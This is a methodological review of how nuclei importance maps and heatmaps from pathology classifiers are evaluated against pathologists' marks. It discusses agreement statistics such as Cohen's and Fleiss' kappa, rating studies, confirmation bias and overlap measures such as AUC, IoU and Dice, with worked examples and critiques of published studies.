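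Recording where pathologists look can substitute for asking them what is important, and it takes no extra time from them. *Robust ROI Detection in Whole Slide Images Guided by Pathologists' Viewing Patterns* (Ghezloo, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used logs of which part of a skin biopsy was on a pathologist's screen. It selected the views in which the pathologist had zoomed in, moved slowly or paused for more than two seconds, and added up the viewing time for each pixel. However, pathologists also look at things that turn out not to matter. Each view also covers an area far larger than a nucleus, so the method can locate important regions but not important cells.

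Pathologists can instead rank concepts, for example by judging nuclear size more relevant than spacing for telling benign from malignant tissue, as they did for BRACS. One ranking for each pair of classes covers every image, so the pathologists have little work to do. However, a ranking doesn't include locations, so it can't be used to check whether a map highlights the right nuclei in a particular RoI, and it doesn't allow for unusual cases. This method also relies on pathologists meaning the same thing by the same term.

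The last option is to show pathologists a finished map and ask how convincing it is. This requires only one answer per image, but the answer applies only to that map, so a new explainer needs a new round of ratings. A rating also doesn't identify the nuclei that the map missed. The main weakness is that the pathologist sees the model's choice before forming an independent view.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

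The percentage of cases on which two people agree can be misleading, because they would agree on some of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater had given each answer as often as they did, but at random. Suppose two pathologists mark the important nuclei among the same 100. Both mark the same 20, both leave 60 unmarked, and each marks 10 that the other does not. They agree on 80 nuclei, so $p_o$ is 0.80. Each has marked 30% of the nuclei, so by chance they would both mark 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% and both skip 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which makes $p_e$ 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

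Correcting for chance agreement matters most when important nuclei are rare. If two pathologists each mark 40 of 1,000 nuclei as important and 20 of those are the same, they agree on 96% of the nuclei, but kappa is only 0.48. Most of the agreement comes from nuclei that neither pathologist marked.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For each item, it takes the share of all pairs of raters who gave the same answer:

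$$P_i = \frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of raters and $n_{ij}$ is the number who put item $i$ in category $j$. If 8 of 13 pathologists call a lesion atypical and 5 do not, 38 of the 78 possible pairs agree, or 49%. The average of $P_i$ over all items serves as $p_o$. For $p_e$, the method squares each category's share of all the answers and adds up the squares.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

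$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha allows for missing answers, which is useful for nuclei because annotators often overlook some of them. On a five-point scale, it can also treat 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5.

All three measures are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but these labels are only conventions. The values depend on how common each category is, so kappas from different studies are only roughly comparable.

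### Agreement on the type of a nucleus

Amgad and colleagues had several pathologists annotate the same fields of view. Alpha between the pathologists was 0.555 for 1,238 nuclei, and rose to 0.661 when the team merged similar types into a few broad groups. The pathologists commonly disagreed over lymphocytes and plasma cells, which often lie together. The team suggests that some pathologists relied more on the surrounding tissue and others more on nuclear detail.

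These figures leave out some of the disagreement because the analysis counted a nucleus only if at least two pathologists had found it. Participants disagreed even more about where there was a nucleus to label than about its type. Fibroblasts, with their pale and scattered nuclei, were especially easy to miss.

To get a single label per nucleus, the team used an algorithm that alternates between estimating the correct labels and estimating how reliable each annotator is, so more reliable annotators count for more. The merged labels are convenient as a reference, but they don't show which nuclei the annotators disagreed on.

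To decide which nuclei determined a diagnosis, pathologists must do more than recognise each nucleus's type. They are therefore likely to agree less about importance than about type, at least in difficult tissue.

### Agreement on breast diagnoses

The best-known figures on breast diagnoses come from Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*. They compared 6,900 interpretations with the consensus of three experts and found that 75.3% agreed. EBSCO's *Atypical Hyperplasia on Breast Biopsy may be Misinterpreted by Experienced Pathologists* reports that each of 115 pathologists read 60 biopsies, with one slide per case, and that the experts' consensus classed 10% of the cases as invasive cancer, 30% as DCIS, 30% as atypical hyperplasia and 30% as benign without atypia.

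Agreement varied widely between diagnoses. In *Progress in Medicine* (2015), the pathologist Andrew Beck contrasted the 96% agreement on invasive cancer with the 48% on atypia. Given the overall average and the mix of cases, agreement on the other two categories must have averaged about 85%. Elmore and colleagues caution that they chose relatively difficult specimens, so the study may overstate the error rate in everyday practice. The lower agreement on atypia is still relevant to BRACS, where atypical tissue is one of the three classes.

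Pathologists also sometimes disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier results in which pathologists re-read biopsies six months after first reporting on them. They repeated their own diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of DCIS cases, but in only 53% of benign cases with atypia. Some of the disagreement about atypia therefore comes from inconsistency within individual readers, which would remain even if one very experienced pathologist were used as the reference.

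Breast pathology specialists also disagree. El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, asked 13 breast pathology experts whether each of 10 biopsies showed atypia. All ten had originally been reported as FEA, one of the two atypical subtypes in BRACS. On average, 64% of the pairs of experts agreed on a case. About 65% of the votes were for atypia, so 54% agreement would be expected by chance alone, and Fleiss' kappa was only 0.22. Gwet's AC1, another agreement coefficient, was 0.33 for the same votes.

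The figure is low partly because the cases selected were ones on which a local group had already failed to agree. Even so, the votes show how much experts can disagree. The 13 experts split 7 to 6 on two cases, and in another they all rejected the original diagnosis and saw no atypia.

After two discussion meetings, kappa rose to 0.6. In one case, a 9–4 vote for atypia became a unanimous 11–0, while in another, a 7–6 vote for atypia became 6–3 against. Fewer experts voted in the second round, and agreement after discussion does not prove that the group is right. BRACS also settled labels by discussion when its three pathologists initially disagreed, so a single label per RoI can hide a disagreement.

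The discussions also showed that, in the most disputed cases, some experts took loss of polarity (cells losing their usual orientation) as a sign of atypia, while others took it as a sign that there was none. This is a problem for any reference based on concepts, because two pathologists could rank the same concept as highly relevant and still draw opposite conclusions from it.

Disagreement over the diagnosis also affects which nuclei pathologists mark. A pathologist who reads an RoI as UDH can't sensibly mark the nuclei that make it ADH. Researchers can give everyone the agreed diagnosis first, but then they are asking pathologists to justify someone else's answer.

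### Agreement on real and generated images

Pathologists who agree about tissue may still disagree about an explanation of a model. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) compared agreement on both in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*. Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, assigned classes to real tissue images and to two kinds of artificial image made from a classifier built on a foundation model.

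A class visualisation is an image adjusted to maximise the model's score for a chosen class. An activation atlas is a grid of images that depicts the model's internal features. To make it, the team recorded the features for many tissue patches, averaged similar ones, and generated an image to match each average.

| Images shown | Choice of classes | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Real tissue | Nine types of colorectal tissue | 0.75 |
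| Class visualisations | Nine types of colorectal tissue | 0.31 |
| Activation atlas | Nine types of colorectal tissue | 0.58 |
| Activation atlas | Four very different groups of cancer | 0.82 |
| Activation atlas | Eleven cancer types | 0.11 |

For the same nine tissue types, pathologists agreed much less on class visualisations than on real tissue. With the atlases, the pathologists agreed well when the cancers looked very different and hardly at all when they had to separate similar ones, such as adenocarcinomas from different organs.

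These images are not nuclei importance maps, so the values don't transfer directly. The results still suggest that researchers should measure agreement on the explanations themselves rather than borrow a figure from studies of diagnosis. Gustav and colleagues also stress that they measured how consistently people interpret the images, not whether the explanations are correct. Even if four pathologists all recognise fat in a class visualisation, their agreement doesn't establish which features the model uses to identify fat in real tissue.

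### How disagreement limits a map's score

If pathologists A and B agree on 82% of nuclei, a map that reproduces A's marks exactly scores 100% against A and 82% against B. The gap reflects which pathologist the researchers used, not the quality of the map.

A good map can agree with pathologists more often than they agree with each other. Suppose every nucleus is either important or not, and each pathologist judges 90% of them correctly, with independent errors. Two pathologists agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens for 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of nuclei. A perfect map would agree with each of them on 90%. A score of 97% against a single pathologist would be suspicious, because the map would have to match many of that person's mistakes.

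This calculation assumes that there is a correct answer and that errors are random. But experts may consistently apply different criteria for atypia, as with loss of polarity. No map could then agree fully with all of them, and averaging their marks would produce a judgement that none of them holds.

Researchers should therefore report a pathologist-to-pathologist score beside the map's score, using the same RoIs, instructions and measure for both. They can score every pathologist against every other and average the results, then score the map against each pathologist. *Panoptic quality should be avoided as a metric* uses this kind of pairwise comparison for the NuCLS annotations, matching the nuclei that both experts in a pair outlined.

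If the reference is a consensus, each pathologist's marks should be scored against a consensus of the other pathologists, because they would otherwise get credit for agreeing with themselves. The importance map should be scored against the same reduced consensus.

Comparing a map's score with the agreement between pathologists also requires a random baseline. For example, a map might score 0.50 where random selection scores 0.20. If pathologists score 0.60 against each other, the map is three quarters of the way from chance to human agreement, but if they score 0.85, it is less than halfway. Error margins should come from resampling whole patients, or at least whole RoIs, because nuclei in the same image are not independent.

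### Ratings of finished maps

Gao and colleagues also included a random baseline in their ratings. Their model gives each plasma cell an attention weight, much like the single-cell model of Ilse and colleagues, and predicts chromosome abnormalities from the weighted cells. Two pathologists reviewed 50 cases, half of which the model had predicted correctly. They rated the biological plausibility of the highlighted cells from 1 to 5. They also rated galleries of 20 cells picked at random from the same patients, without knowing which galleries were random.

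The model's cells received an average rating of 4.1 and the random cells 2.8. Because the random cells already scored close to the middle of the scale, the 1.3-point difference is more informative than the 4.1 alone. The difference was statistically significant.

The pathologists found the evidence for correct predictions more convincing (average rating 4.5) than the evidence for incorrect ones (3.6). They still rated the evidence for incorrect predictions well above the average for random cells, so a fairly plausible explanation does not guarantee a correct prediction.

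In a second comparison, the model's top 20% of cells had an average overlap of 68.3% with the cells that at least one pathologist had marked. Gao and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 between the two pathologists, but don't say whether it refers to the ratings or the marked cells. Kappa and overlap are different measures, so we can't tell from these figures whether the model agreed with the pathologists as well as they agreed with each other.

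The study concerns bone marrow smears, in which cells lie spread out on the glass. Smears have no ducts and little tissue architecture to judge, so selecting individual cells is a more natural task than in a breast biopsy. The study is useful mainly as an example of how to run a rating study.

In *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a simpler design for gastrointestinal cancer. Three pathologists with more than ten years of experience each reviewed 100 images. They saw a heatmap and the model's outlines of different tissues, and decided whether the model had focused on the structures they considered critical. They said yes 86.4% of the time, with individual rates from 84% to 89%. They disagreed on about 12% of the images, mostly where the tumour's edge was blurred or tissue types overlapped.

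This looks like a stronger result than the one for myeloma, but the paper describes no random or otherwise altered heatmaps. In a small image that is almost entirely tumour, nearly any heatmap will highlight tumour. The experts also saw the tissue outlines, and good outlines may have improved their opinion of the heatmap.

Feng and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 between the experts and the model, which is hard to interpret because the model produced the heatmap but gave no yes-or-no verdict on it. If we treat its verdict as always "yes", kappa is zero whatever the experts answer. A kappa between the experts themselves would make more sense, but the reported percentages imply a value of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, not 0.79. The 86.4% is therefore best read as an approval rate.

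Ghezloo and colleagues asked three dermatopathologists whether heatmaps for 35 skin biopsies matched their own viewing behaviour (yes, somewhat or no), and whether each heatmap's most intense region included the area most representative of their diagnosis. Ghezloo and colleagues report that all three considered the model effective in both respects.

The raters had co-written the paper and had met beforehand to agree on what the questions meant. Such a meeting makes the answers more consistent but less independent. Only 27% of the area that the best model highlighted matched the recorded viewing behaviour, and the model found 53% of the area that the recordings marked. Ghezloo and colleagues argue that the recordings had missed some important regions. The second question was also lenient, since a heatmap could highlight far too much and still pass if its brightest part was in the right place.

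These heatmaps predict where a pathologist would look. They don't explain why a classifier made a diagnosis, even if they receive perfect ratings.

### Confirmation bias and what controls can remove

Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. A pathologist who knows that an RoI is malignant and sees several nuclei marked in red can usually find something abnormal about them, but might have found equally good reasons to accept a different set.

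The myeloma study may contain an example. In eight cases, the overlap between the model's cells and the pathologists' marks was below 50%. In three of these, the model had selected cells with staining artefacts. In the other five, the pathologists looked again after learning which cells the model had selected, and now agreed that these cells had features of the abnormality. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may detect subtle variants that experts overlook. That is possible, but by then the pathologists knew what they were expected to see. A fairer test would have presented random cells as the model's selection in some cases and counted how often the pathologists agreed with those too.

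Blinding removes some of this bias. Raters who don't know which images come from the model can't favour or distrust them for that reason, and if they also don't know the model's prediction, they can't look for evidence to support it. Random controls account for a separate problem, raters' tendency to give some credit to almost any selection of cells.

Neither measure is enough to show that a map reflects the particular model. Pathologists may prefer any selection of large, dark, irregular nuclei to a random one, in which case a simple rule that picks the largest nuclei would also beat the random control. Better controls would include such a rule, a map for a different class, and a map from a network with random parameters. If these did as well as the real map, the ratings would mostly reflect pathologists' preference for abnormal-looking cells.

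Collecting the pathologists' own marks before they see any map also helps, because the map could influence them. In NuCLS, pathologists labelled the same fields with and without the software's suggestions, and their two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.87, compared with 0.74 for non-pathologists. Pathologists thus seem fairly resistant to suggestions about a nucleus's type, but they could be easier to sway on its importance, where the criteria are much less definite.

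A pathologist's plausibility rating doesn't show whether they understood the map or how they would use it. In *The Explainability Paradox*, Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues (2022) used qualitative and quantitative methods to study how users interact with samples of current explanation techniques for digital pathology. They concluded that developers face difficult dilemmas, and they proposed design principles to make explanations safer and more effective. Researchers could test understanding directly, for example by asking pathologists to use the maps to predict the model's answers on new images.

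### The lack of a shared benchmark

Each of these rating studies used its own images, questions and raters. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 studies and found that the field as a whole lacks a shared dataset for evaluating explanations, reference explanations and a standard protocol, and that most researchers judge heatmaps by eye.

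Scores from different papers can't be ranked against each other. The 68.3% overlap for myeloma and the 86.4% approval for gastrointestinal cancer come from different tissues and different questions, and only the myeloma study included a random control. Existing datasets fill only part of the gap. NuCLS has several annotators per nucleus but records only the nucleus type, and BRACS has expert diagnoses for whole regions of interest rather than individual nuclei.

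Innani and colleagues call for a public benchmark that covers several organs, institutions, scanners and staining protocols. It would include regions marked by experts, reference labels for concepts, and standard measures of faithfulness and stability. It would also include annotations from several pathologists to capture how much they vary. For nuclei importance maps, this means releasing each pathologist's marks separately, because no one can calculate agreement from a consensus alone.

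## Scoring overlap between important nuclei and nuclei marked by pathologists

If pathologists have marked individual nuclei, researchers can compare those marks directly with a nuclei importance map. The map has a number for every nucleus, while the marks are usually just yes or no. Some measures therefore test whether the marked nuclei rank above the others. The rest select nuclei from the map, such as the top 25, and count how many the pathologist also marked.

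### Measures that use every score

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows what happens as a cut-off moves from the highest importance score to the lowest. At each step, it plots the share of marked nuclei above the cut-off against the share of unmarked nuclei above it. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen marked nucleus has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one:

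$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|M|\,|U|}\sum_{i\in M}\sum_{j\in U}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\right)$$

Here $M$ is the set of marked nuclei, $U$ the set of unmarked ones and $s_i$ the score of nucleus $i$. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as half a point. An AUC of 1 means every marked nucleus scores higher than every unmarked one, and 0.5 is chance level.

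An AUC below 0.5 means that the map tends to rank the marked nuclei below the unmarked ones. This can happen with attention weights. *No negatives needed* (2025), a study of tumour detection in whole slides, reports some "inverted" attention heatmaps. The model's tumour scores for individual patches agreed with the tumour annotations much better than its attention weights did.

Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking. Precision is the share of selected nuclei that the pathologist marked. To calculate the average, one goes down the ranking, notes the precision at each marked nucleus, and takes the mean:

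$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\mathrm{precision}(r_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of marked nucleus $i$ and $\mathrm{precision}(r)$ is the share of marked nuclei among the top $r$. *CAR-MIL* (2026) uses a close relative, the area under the precision-recall curve. It averages the result for patches that support a class with the result, using reversed scores, for patches that count against it. GraphGrad-CAM could not do well on evidence against a class, because it sets all negative scores to zero.

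The importance share is the sum of the scores on marked nuclei divided by the sum of all scores. It requires non-negative scores. Adding 0.1 to every score changes the share but not the ranking, so the AUC stays the same.

These three measures need no cut-off and work with yes-or-no marks. Rank correlation also needs no cut-off but is only worthwhile with graded marks, for example if the pathologist has put the nuclei in order of relevance. Without ties, Spearman's version is

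$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of nucleus $i$ and $n$ is the number of nuclei. If a map ranks five nuclei 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the pathologist ranks the same nuclei 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho$ is 0.8. Nobody can sensibly put 1,468 nuclei in order, so a rating on a short scale is more realistic. With yes-or-no marks, rank correlation is only a rescaled AUC.

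### Measures that need a cut-off

Precision among the top $k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring nuclei that the pathologist marked. Intersection over union (IoU) and the Dice coefficient also penalise marked nuclei that the map leaves out. If $S$ is the set of selected nuclei,

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|S\cap M|}{|S\cup M|},\qquad \mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2\,|S\cap M|}{|S|+|M|}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1+\mathrm{IoU}}$$

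For a single image, either value can be calculated from the other, so reporting both adds no evidence. Dice is the same as the F1 score. Researchers can also calculate Cohen's kappa from the same selection.

### Ten nuclei, then a hundred

Suppose a map gives ten nuclei the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and the pathologist marks the 1st, 2nd, 4th and 7th. The four marked and six unmarked nuclei form 24 pairs. The 1st and 2nd nuclei outscore all six unmarked ones, the 4th outscores five and the 7th outscores three, so the AUC is 20/24 = 0.83. The precision values at the four marked nuclei are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, so the average precision is 0.83. The marked nuclei account for 2.6 of the total score of 4.55, a share of 0.57.

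The other measures use the map's four highest-scoring nuclei. The pathologist marked three of these, so the precision is 0.75. The two selections cover five nuclei in total, which gives an IoU of 3/5 = 0.60 and a Dice of 6/8 = 0.75. The selections match on eight of the ten nuclei (80%), compared with 52% expected by chance, so kappa is 0.58.

We now add 90 unmarked nuclei, such as stromal cells far from the lesion, each with a score of 0.01. The last two columns of the table show the average result when we assign the same scores to nuclei at random.

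| Measure | Cut-off? | 10 nuclei | 100 nuclei | Random, 10 | Random, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | No | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | No | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Importance share | No | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Top-4 precision | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| IoU | Yes | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Dice | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Kappa | Yes | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |

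The AUC rises to 0.99 because 360 of the 384 pairs now involve an easy nucleus. The top of the map's ranking, which is the part a pathologist looks at, still contains the same mistakes, so top-4 precision, IoU and Dice do not change. But their random baselines fall sharply, so a precision of 0.75 is a better result among 100 nuclei than among ten. Kappa accounts for this. When the map selects as many nuclei as the pathologist marked, kappa is the precision rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1.

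The effect is larger in real tissue. An average malignant RoI in BRACS has 2,521 nuclei. If a pathologist marks 25 of them and a map ranks 100 unmarked nuclei above all 25, the AUC is 0.96, but none of the top 100 nuclei are marked and the average precision is 0.11. When marked nuclei are rare, a high AUC alone is weak evidence that the red nuclei on the map are the ones a pathologist would choose.

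AUC is still convenient for comparing explainers on the same slides because chance is 0.5 in every image. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) compares maps of 45 lymph node slides from CAMELYON16, a dataset for finding breast cancer metastases. The average AUC over patches was 0.949 for a method called WaFR, 0.744 for LIME, 0.625 for hiding one region at a time and 0.608 for hiding random regions. Resampling whole slides gave an error margin of 0.15 to 0.26 for WaFR's lead over LIME, although the two were much closer in a test of faithfulness. A tumour may fill only a small part of such a slide, so even an AUC of 0.949 is not enough to tell how many of the highlighted patches contain tumour.

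### Cancer cells in breast, skin and lung tissue

Hägele and colleagues used ROC AUC to check their LRP heatmaps cell by cell. For each of three cancers, a pathologist labelled the cells in five tissue tiles kept out of training. The tiles were 1,000 to 2,000 pixels on a side and represented a wide range of tissue. The pathologist left out cells too ambiguous to identify, which probably makes the test somewhat easier than everyday practice.

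| Cancer | Labelled cells | Cancer cells | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 1,803 | 820 | 45% |
| Melanoma (skin) | 3,961 | 2,247 | 57% |
| Lung | 2,722 | 1,650 | 61% |

Each cell's score was the average positive relevance in a circle around it. The pathologist also outlined blood vessels, dead tissue and artefacts, and each of these areas counted as one structure. The team used two kinds of baseline. Heatmaps of all zeros or all ones have an AUC of exactly 0.5, and random heatmaps gave 0.5 ± 0.0002 over 100 runs. The real heatmaps were clearly better for all three cancers.

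About half of the labelled cells were cancer cells, so the AUC was not inflated by many easy negatives. However, the ±0.0002 is too narrow to use as a margin of error. If each of the 1,803 breast cells received a random score, the AUC would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.014. The true uncertainty is even larger because there are only five tiles per cancer and cells in the same tile resemble each other.

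The curves for breast and lung had similar shapes and high AUCs, while the melanoma curve flattened at low relevance values. The team traced this to two of the five melanoma tiles, where lymphocytes had moved into the tumour. These immune cells had received small but positive relevance for the class "cancer". Without the two tiles, the melanoma AUC rose to 94%.

That figure applies only to melanoma without lymphocytes in the tumour. The AUC for all five tiles is the fairer summary, because the team chose the exclusion after seeing the result and such lymphocytes are common in melanoma. The exclusion helps locate the disagreement, but two explanations remain possible.

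The network may be using lymphocytes as evidence of cancer. Hägele and colleagues point out that a network can learn this if most of its tumour images contain lymphocytes and few of its healthy ones do. The heatmap would then be accurate, and the lower AUC would reflect a weakness in the classifier. Alternatively, the scoring method may have lowered the AUC. The team sized the circles for cancer cells, so a circle around a smaller lymphocyte can pick up relevance from the tumour cell beside it. Testing the network on patches with many lymphocytes but no tumour would help decide between these explanations. A measure based only on the top-ranked cells could have missed the problem, because the lymphocytes' relevance was low.

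In another experiment, the cell-level AUC reflected a fault the team introduced deliberately. They trained a network on breast patches labelled according to the central cell alone. Its heatmaps concentrated on the centre, and the network sometimes missed cancer elsewhere. Training on randomly shifted crops spread the relevance more evenly and improved the AUC by 5% on seven fully labelled tiles.

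### How the cut-off affects the score

In *KS-GNNExplainer*, Abdous et al. (2023) scored graph explainers against labelled tumour and non-tumour nuclei in BreCaHAD, a collection of breast cancer images. They counted every nucleus with an importance of at least 0.5 as a predicted tumour nucleus. Their own method, KS-GNNExplainer, extends GNNExplainer to look for patterns that several images share.

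| Explainer | Average F1 | F1, non-tumour | F1, tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS-GNNExplainer | 0.697 | 0.669 | 0.725 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.687 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.549 | 0.503 | 0.595 |
| GraphLRP | 0.489 | 0.553 | 0.426 |

Labelling each nucleus by coin toss would score 0.50 on average if the two types were equally common and slightly less if they were not. GraphLRP therefore did about as well as chance, and Grad-CAM only a little better. But the cut-off of 0.5, which suits GNNExplainer's nearly binary scores, has no special meaning for the more gradual scores of Grad-CAM and GraphLRP. Those two methods might do better with a different cut-off or with AUC as the measure.

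A very low cut-off can hide differences between maps. In *Evaluation and Comparison of CNN Visual Explanations for Histopathology*, Graziani, Lompech and colleagues examined a network that detects tumour in breast and lymph node tissue. They compared its heatmaps from LIME, CAM, Grad-CAM (which developed from CAM) and Grad-CAM++ with the outlines of neoplastic, inflammatory, epithelial and connective nuclei in 100 images. They set the cut-off so that the heatmaps covered 60% of the pixels on average in tumour images.

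For every method, the important nuclei overlapped most with the neoplastic nuclei, which were also the most numerous. A network with random parameters had almost the same overlap, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the overlap does not show that the trained network had learned to use neoplastic nuclei. The team concluded that the alignment with clinically relevant nuclei was only apparent.

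The untrained network was a valuable control, but the 60% cut-off makes it hard for any map to score well above chance. If neoplastic nuclei cover 20% of an image, selecting 60% of the pixels at random gives an IoU of about 0.18, while a map that covers all of these nuclei reaches only 0.33. For a type of nucleus that covers 5% of the image, the two figures are 0.05 and 0.08. At this cut-off, IoU depends heavily on how common a type of nucleus is.

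In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, Costa da Silva (2026) tested several cut-offs and compared heatmaps for three networks that detect metastases in small patches of lymph node. The table shows the results for the most accurate network. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the pixels. Otsu's method sets the automatic cut-off by splitting an image's values into a bright and a dark group.

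| Method | IoU, cut-off 0.3 | IoU, automatic | IoU, cut-off 0.7 | Dice, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| LIME, average of three segmentations | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| SHAP | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

The methods kept the same order at every cut-off, which supports the ranking, but their IoU values were much less stable. Changing the cut-off shifted the IoU of Grad-CAM++ by 0.12, almost as much as the 0.14 difference between the best and worst methods at the automatic setting. IoU values from papers that used different cut-offs are therefore hard to compare.

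The study included only tumour patches that the network had classified correctly and dropped heatmaps with fewer than 5% of their pixels above the automatic cut-off. Both choices can remove cases where a map performs poorly. The results also lack a random baseline.

Costa da Silva reports a correlation of 0.81 between the networks' classification AUC and their IoU across 15 combinations of network and method, and suggests that better classifiers produce better explanations. But the correlation calculated from the published averages is only about 0.50, and all 15 combinations come from three networks.

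### What the reference masks contain

A more serious question is where this study's reference masks came from. Its images come from the PatchCamelyon (PCam) dataset, which has one label per patch. According to the dataset's page, *PatchCamelyon (PCam)*, a patch of 96 by 96 pixels is positive if its central 32 by 32 pixels contain at least one pixel of tumour. Tumour outside that centre does not affect the label.

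Costa da Silva describes 2,847 positive test patches with pixel-level annotations, and says PCam's creators transferred these from the original CAMELYON16 slides. However, the files on PCam's page contain only images, labels and information about the source slides. *The PatchCamelyon benchmark dataset (PCAM)* (Veeling, 2018) also lists a mask file, but only for the training patches. Someone who knew the position of each test patch could rebuild its mask from the CAMELYON16 annotations, but the study doesn't describe doing this. Its data are available on request, so outsiders can't readily check the IoU values against the public files.

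Even correct masks would be a poor match for this task. A network that had learned the labelling rule perfectly could ignore everything outside the central square, which is one ninth of the patch. In a patch full of tumour, an accurate map of that network would have an IoU of at most 0.11 with the tumour mask, while a map that highlighted a random half of the patch would score 0.50. The masks also outline areas of tumour rather than single nuclei, so a high IoU would not show that a method had picked out the right cells.

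Researchers who score whole patches have to decide how much tumour makes a patch positive. *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026) requires tumour to cover at least 1% of the patch, while *No negatives needed* requires more than 50%. A map that highlights a patch with 20% tumour is therefore correct under the first rule but raises a false alarm under the second. The same problem arises when researchers label nuclei using a pathologist's outline, since some nuclei lie across the line.

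*Interpretable CRAM‑Enhanced Lightweight Dual‑Branch CNN for Real‑Time Breast Cancer Histopathology* reports an IoU with tumour regions of 0.43 for malignant samples and 0.05 for benign ones, and interprets the low benign value as a sign that the network correctly avoided suspicious areas. But a map that highlights arbitrary parts of benign tissue would also score close to zero. To evaluate a map for a benign or atypical prediction, pathologists would have to mark the nuclei that support that diagnosis.

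### Missing marks and missed nuclei

All these measures treat an unmarked nucleus as irrelevant, which penalises a map wherever the marking is incomplete. If the 3rd nucleus in the ten-nucleus example was relevant but unmarked, correcting its label raises the top-4 precision from 0.75 to 1 and the AUC from 0.83 to 0.92. To avoid this problem, pathologists could mark every relevant nucleus in a few small areas, or they could label nuclei as relevant, irrelevant or not assessed, and the score would leave out the last group.

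In *From slides (through tiles) to pixels*, Bertolini, Le and colleagues (2023) trained a network on slide labels alone to detect necrosis, or dead tissue, in rat livers. They computed heatmaps for tiles of 512 by 512 pixels and compared these with areas that pathologists had outlined. Because the outlines were incomplete, they excluded tiles that had none.

The team rejected IoU for this comparison because their cut-off fixed the size of the highlighted area. If a heatmap keeps the top 5% of pixels and the lesion covers 40% of the tile, the IoU cannot exceed 0.125, even if every highlighted pixel lies in the lesion. They used precision instead and found that 40–50% of the highlighted area lay within the pathologists' outlines. This share hardly changed with the cut-off. Even the top 5% of pixels touched an outline in more than 90% of tiles.

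The team took this stability as evidence that the heatmaps did not succeed just by highlighting enough pixels. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random map's precision is also the same at every cut-off, equal to the share of the tile that the pathologists outlined. A precision of 40–50% is therefore informative only if the lesions covered clearly less than that share of the tiles. Touching an outline is also easy, since 5% of a tile is about 13,000 pixels. That many pixels scattered at random would almost always hit a lesion of any size, although a compact patch placed at random would miss more often.

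The paper derives baselines for two random maps that each keep a share $q$ of the pixels. The expected precision is $q$ and the expected IoU is $q/(2-q)$, or 0.10 and 0.05 when $q$ is 10%. These formulas apply only when both selections are the same size, which is rarely true of a heatmap and a pathologist's outline.

The heatmaps often followed the border between healthy and dead tissue, so roughly half of the highlighted area would fall outside the outlines. Bertolini and colleagues consider this consistent with the network's training, which only required it to decide whether a slide contained necrosis. An abrupt change in the tissue is a good sign of necrosis. If the network relies on that change, an accurate map would have a precision near 0.5.

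To fill the gaps in the outlines, the team also trained a separate network to segment necrosis and used its output as a second reference. Precision against this reference was about 0.55. The network provides a reference for every tile, but the score then measures agreement between two models and is affected by the segmentation network's mistakes.

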